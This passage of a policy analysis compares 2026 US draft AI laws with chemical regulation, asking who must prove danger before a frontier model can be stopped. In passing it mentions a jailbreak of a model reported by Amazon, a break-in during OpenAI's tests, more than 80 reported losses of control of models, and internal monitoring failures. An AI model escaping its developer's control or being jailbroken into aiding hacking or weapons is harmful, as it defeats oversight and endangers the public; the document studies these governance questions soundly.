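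A government could still order large hosting companies to remove the files, which would keep the model from many casual users. The developer could also decline to publish the next version. But neither step would do much about an attacker who already had a copy.

The danger from published weights may shrink over time. Once engineers fix the flaws that a model can find, the model is less useful for hacking. Defences against biological weapons improve much more slowly, so a model that could help make these weapons might remain dangerous for many years.

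### How quickly authorities acted, compared with chemicals

| Case | Evidence | Official action | Time between them | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Amazon's report, June 2026 | Suspension, 12 June 2026 | Probably a few days | Controls lifted after 18 days |
| Hugging Face break-in | Attack, 11 July 2026 | California's suit, 16 November 2026 | Four months | Case pending |
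| PFAS | DuPont's rat studies, around 1961 | EPA's action against DuPont, 2004 | About 43 years | Fine and a phase-out of PFOA |
| Asbestos | Start of EPA's work on a rule, 1979 | Ban, 1989 | 10 years | Court struck down most of it in 1991; new ban in 2024 |
| 1-bromopropane | EPA's risk evaluation, 2020 | No final rule by late June 2026 | Nearly six years so far | Still waiting for the rule |

Authorities acted much faster on AI, but the comparison is biased in their favor. Hugging Face could see that somebody was attacking it, while a chemical that slowly damages the liver may go unnoticed for decades. Frontier models are also too new for anyone to have waited 40 years to act, and the table would not show any slow damage that an AI system may be doing now.

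The Fable directive was the fastest of these actions, taking days, and the one for which the government published the least evidence. Anthropic complied without a court having examined the reasons, so the directive's speed is not evidence that a regulator could prove danger quickly. EPA takes years to prepare a public record that can hold up in court.

In both main AI cases, the authorities depended on someone outside the developer. Amazon reported the jailbreak, and Hugging Face noticed the attack. Chemical regulators have also relied on luck, as when the farmer's lawyer sent them the file on PFOA. Nobody knows how many dangers went unreported because no outsider happened to see them. California received the figure of more than 80 losses of control only after its attorney general had started asking questions.

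These cases also leave out the accidents that fear of lawsuits prevented, so they make after-the-fact enforcement look less effective than it is, by an unknown amount. In the month before Fable's launch, for example, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards. It may have been worried about liability, its reputation, the government or the harm a hacker could do, and an outsider can't tell how much each concern mattered. A ruling in California's case could provide some evidence if developers disclosed enough for researchers to compare how they secured their tests before and after it.

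## How the draft laws of 2026 divide the burden

The order against Fable 5 relied on export controls, and California's suit against OpenAI relies on nuisance and unfair competition law, because Congress has never given officials a power designed for dangerous AI models. Several proposals from 2026 would create one. Most would also make developers show their test results to outsiders. The proposals differ on who must persuade whom before the government can stop a model.

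The most detailed draft is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It grew out of their Great American AI Act, a longer discussion draft from June that would have overridden some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced the shorter bill on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating another bill. They had published no text by mid-September, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), so what the public knows about the bill comes from aides and lobbyists.

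Politico published a confidential draft by Anthropic on 16 October, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined different rules at the end of November. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. None of these proposals is law. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then will lapse.

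| | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft | Anthropic's draft | Amodei's outline | Sanders and Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces evidence | Developer and outside auditors | Developer, on request, and government auditors | Developer and registered evaluators | Developer, outside testers and evaluators inside the company | Prosecutors |
| Who can stop a model | Commerce secretary | The government | A federal judge | The government | Congress, through the ban |
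| What they must find | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Undecided | Foreseeable and imminent risk | Risky training | A system of a banned kind |
| Who must go to court | Developer | Developer | Government | No bill text yet | Government |
| Default outcome | Release goes ahead | Release apparently goes ahead | Release goes ahead | A much stronger model waits before helping to build the next | Advanced development stops |
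| Internal use covered? | Yes | Reports mention only release | Apparently | Yes | Yes |
| Nearest chemical rule | REACH files audited later, plus an emergency stop | ECHA's requests for missing data, plus a power to block | TSCA's section 6, where EPA must prove risk | TSCA's waiting period before 2016 | PCBs, which Congress singled out in TSCA itself |

None of the five draft laws clearly copies the rule for new chemicals, which bars production until EPA finishes its review. Sexton, who wants such a rule for AI, complains that neither the FRONTIER Act nor the draft it came from requires anyone to decide before a model's public release whether to block it.

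### What the FRONTIER Act asks of developers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers by size. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish a report on it by the day of release and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and pay an outside auditor to check its compliance each year. Besides following their own framework, the largest companies, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their precautions are adequate.

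The bill counts precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The original TSCA weighed risks against costs in much the same way. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing a $50 billion disaster, which is an expected loss of $500 million. A popular model could easily be worth more than that to its users, so it would pass, even though many people would think that risk far too high.

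An IVO must report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer has 14 days to say how it will address any problems, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether that is enough. But a bad report does not stop a release. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, cooperate with it or file the paperwork, but no fine for leaving a problem unsolved. The department's rules could, however, specify when a fix is compulsory.

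IVOs also carry a burden of proof. To get a licence, an IVO must demonstrate that it is independent of the AI industry. If a model it has verified turns out to lack adequate precautions, the IVO loses its licence unless it can show that it identified the fault and recommended a fix, and that the developer failed to act. This gives an IVO a good reason to record the faults it finds. The threat of a lawsuit adds almost no incentive, because a victim could win only by proving willful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence.

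The rules on incidents go further than California's. A developer would have 72 hours to report any loss of control of a model, even if no one was hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in, but only after Hugging Face told the company about it.

The bill would still require little of a laboratory with rich investors and no sales. The laboratory would have to publish a report on each model, including any risk assessments made under its safety framework. But the bill doesn't require a company with less than $50 million in revenue to have a framework, so that part of the report could be empty.

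### The power to switch a model off

The secretary of commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". Much like California's SB 53, the bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Such a risk is imminent if it is "present or impending".

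Read literally, this requires a present risk, even if the disaster itself is distant or unlikely. A 10 percent chance that a model will help someone release a pathogen next year could count as a material risk that exists today. That reading would avoid a problem in the House Republicans' chemical draft, which would require EPA to ignore hazards that are less likely than not. A judge might still give "imminent" its everyday meaning, but the sponsors could prevent this by stating that a small chance of a very large harm is enough.

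The secretary can begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination, takes effect when the developer receives it, and lasts up to 45 days. A final order requires a written finding with reasons and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the secretary "bears the burden of justifying the order". This applies at a hearing that the developer can request within 10 days, where the secretary can choose the hearing officer and has to show only that "adequate evidence" supports the order. To challenge the order further, the developer has to sue, which it generally can't do until the order is final. The order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it, and the judge can overturn it only if it is arbitrary, capricious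 or otherwise unlawful. The developer therefore carries most of the burden in court.

This could still be a serious check. In September 2026, in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, the Fifth Circuit threw out EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride under the substantial evidence test. The Ninth Circuit considers that test similar in practice to the "arbitrary and capricious" one. The secretary would also have to give the developer all the information behind the order, publish a final order, and lift any order once its stated conditions were met. The government did not have to do any of this for Fable 5.

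Two other clauses deal with problems that chemical regulators know well. An order covers modified versions of the model and new models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so a developer could not escape the order by renaming the model. The bill would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That should prevent another improvised suspension on those grounds, though an official could still give a different reason, such as a risk short of catastrophe.

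### Who has to go to court

Under the Senate draft, AI companies would have a "duty of care" to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). Three days later, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the commerce secretary might also be able to ask a developer for proof that it was taking reasonable steps, and to send in government auditors.

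This comes closer than the FRONTIER Act to putting the burden of proof on developers, because the secretary could ask for proof without first finding a danger. EPA lacked that power for most of TSCA's history. But how much developers would have to prove under "reasonable steps" depends on what "reasonable" means, which Reuters could not establish. The senators also had not settled how much power the government would have to block a model, or who would run the tests. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted the national laboratories to run them.

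Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court in Washington before it could stop a model, and make a detailed case separate from any outside evaluator's findings. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The EPA has a lighter burden under section 6 of the Toxic Substances Control Act, because it can issue a rule first and a court must uphold the rule if substantial evidence supports it.

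The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Calvin thinks the draft would probably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today, since it would also prevent state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

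In June, Anthropic proposed a stronger framework that would have let governments block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. By October, the risk also had to be imminent. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that a company spokesperson nevertheless told reporters the bill represented the June proposals. After the criticism, Anthropic called the part that overrides state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Hashim adds that the company suggested later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

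There is a respectable argument for making the government go to a judge first. In June the government switched off two of Anthropic's models without publishing any evidence, and a judge would at least have asked for some. Federal judges can also issue emergency orders within days. But the draft would be more convincing if it let the government suspend a model for a week or two while it prepared its case. Without that power, the model would stay in use during the case, and if the developer had published its weights, a government win would achieve very little.

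The two sides may also have fought over this in the Senate. Anthropic's objection to giving the Commerce Department ongoing power to block models helped put the senators' agreement on hold, according to the news service Newsquawk's brief summary of Punchbowl's reporting.

### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

TechSpot mocks Anthropic's threshold for implying that $999 million in damage and 49 deaths don't matter. The same criticism applies to the FRONTIER Act and California's law, which use almost the same numbers. It is slightly unfair, because officials would have to show a risk of an accident that large, not wait for 50 people to die, and any threshold excludes something just below it.

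The words "single incident" in the FRONTIER Act are a bigger problem. Suppose criminals use a model to steal $10,000 from each of 200,000 people. The total is $2 billion, but if each theft counts as a separate incident, none comes close to the threshold. A chatbot that harmed many vulnerable users one at a time would not qualify either, nor would slow damage like that done by PFAS. These bills leave such harms to lawsuits and other laws. In October a House Democrat published a draft that would make suing AI developers easier, on the same day Cantwell released a framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

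### One model under three bills

Suppose one of the largest developers finishes a new model and tests whether it helps amateurs plan the production of a pathogen. Of 40 volunteers who use the model, 12 produce a workable plan, compared with 8 of 40 who use only a search engine. The difference is 10 percentage points, but with so few volunteers the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 9-point reduction to a 29-point increase. Government experts put the chance that the model would contribute to a mass-casualty attack at 10 percent. The developer thinks the chance is far lower and wants to release the model on Monday.

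Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer publishes its report on Monday and the model goes on sale. The company's IVO may already have seen the results. If it thinks they show an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the secretary, who can then suspend the model immediately. The secretary could also have suspended it the week before, since the power covers unreleased models. An order would probably survive in court, because a judge would have to find it arbitrary, and a 10 percent chance of mass death is a good reason to suspend a model. If the secretary does nothing, nobody else in the federal government can suspend the model on those grounds.

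The Senate draft would let the secretary ask the developer to prove that it had taken reasonable steps. The secretary could also send auditors to repeat the test with more volunteers. The model would apparently go on sale in the meantime unless the government blocked it. If it did, the outcome would depend on how closely a judge examined the decision, which the senators left open.

Under Anthropic's draft, the model goes on sale and probably stays on sale. The department would have to persuade a judge, who would not have to defer to its experts, that the risk is foreseeable and imminent. The developer's lawyers would point out that the test can't rule out that the model makes amateurs worse at the task. The judge would also have to consider the cost to the company and its customers.

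When the evidence is inconclusive, each AI bill lets the developer release the model, though the bills differ in how easily one official can change that afterwards. For a new industrial chemical, by contrast, a lack of information is enough to hold up production until EPA issues an order.

A mistaken suspension would also be expensive. If the secretary used the full 45 days and then the 90, the model would be off the market for about four and a half months. At the $40 million a month in the theory section's worked example, that would cost $180 million. A larger trial might settle the question sooner, and the bill lets the secretary state in the order what result would be enough to lift the suspension.

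### A waiting period and a ban

Amodei's outline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) is mostly about how developers build their models. It proposes compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside each company, and limits on the speed of development. The government could block risky training. A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

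The wait resembles the 90 days' notice that a company had to give EPA before making a new chemical. One useful difference is that the model may be running only inside the company during the wait. Before 2016, most new chemicals could go ahead after the 90 days without a formal determination. A waiting period only postpones the risk if nobody has to reach a decision by day 90. Evaluators already inside the company should at least be able to start work on the first day.

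Lifland (2026) thinks Amodei asks for too little. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, so the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

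The Sanders and Casar bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a new federal department to oversee the field, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). TechSpot reports that developers who broke the ban could go to prison for 20 years.

Congress itself would decide that superintelligence is dangerous, as it did with PCBs, so no regulator would need to prove that a particular system was harmful. But PCBs are a known family of molecules, and there is no agreed test for superintelligence. Because the penalty is criminal, prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a system fell within the ban. Reason objects that the ban could cover models that millions of people already use if Congress defined the traits of superintelligence loosely.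 Under a strict definition, prosecutors might be unable to prove their case until the system existed. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. That might be easier to define, but AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so Congress would have to decide how much AI help to allow.

### Capture, politics and delay

Sexton warns that IVOs could become rubber stamps because the laboratories they audit would pay them. The FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent this through licences, conflict-of-interest rules and an annual GAO report on whether IVOs are independent. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, expects these evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

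Large companies might also use regulation against smaller rivals. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". That complaint applies less to the FRONTIER Act, which reserves its most expensive duties for companies that have spent at least $10 billion. A sceptic could answer that large companies will have years to shape the rules before a growing rival has to follow them.

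Supporters of IVOs argue that they would be quicker than a government agency and harder for the White House to influence. Sexton thinks the FRONTIER Act gives up part of this advantage, because only the secretary of commerce, a political appointee, can suspend a model. The secretary could suspend a disfavoured company's model for weeks before any court could examine the evidence, or ignore an IVO's warning about a favoured company's model. A law could reduce the risk of ignored warnings by requiring the secretary to answer each referral in writing within a few days.

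Delay is likely if the office has no staff. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, criticizes how little the bill does to set up that office. The new under secretary for AI security would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, and would then license every IVO and review every incident report. The bill provides for fees to cover the register of developers but no money for the rest of the office's work. The original Great American AI Act draft would have given CAISI at least $100 million a year, according to Sexton. Because the FRONTIER Act lets models go on sale without review, a shortage of staff would mostly put the public at risk, as it did at EPA before 2016.

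Safety groups also object to losing the state laws. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organisations asked the Senate for binding standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits that include models companies use internally, and freedom for states to go further. The FRONTIER Act meets some of these demands, but it would replace most of the rules that California, New York and Illinois have passed for frontier developers. If Congress then failed to fund the new office, developers could face less scrutiny than they do now. Any of these bills would need the president's signature, and Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate.

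### Regulating the company instead of the model

A rule that requires proof for each model has to define what counts as a model, and developers change theirs constantly. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, suggests instead regulating companies that spend very large sums on AI research and development, with rules that cover how each company works as a whole. They argue that the amount of computing used to train a model is a poor guide to its danger, partly because newer models gain much of their ability from computing done after the initial training. Many of the risks also come from activities that aren't tied to a single release, such as weak security or reckless internal use.

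The developer would then have to show that it could handle dangerous models competently in general, by testing them properly, protecting their weights, monitoring what they did internally and listening to staff who raised concerns. An inspector could check this throughout the year without having to finish before each launch. Helen Toner, of the research centre CSET, has made a related proposal for regular, perhaps quarterly, assessments of the most capable models inside each company, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026).

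This approach would have been more useful than a check at release in the Hugging Face case, where the failure was in how OpenAI ran and monitored its tests. It also suits an industry in which five or ten companies matter most. The FRONTIER Act already includes much of this approach, since its heavier duties depend on a company's revenue and spending, and an IVO examines how the company is run as well as the risks of its models.

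A well-run company can still build a dangerous model, though, and a good inspection report from March is weak evidence that a model finished in June couldn't help someone make a weapon. The law also wouldn't cover small groups that modify downloaded models. And regulating companies still leaves lawmakers to decide whether a developer whose monitoring fails an inspection must stop releasing models until it proves the problem is fixed, or may continue until the government proves that the next model is dangerous.
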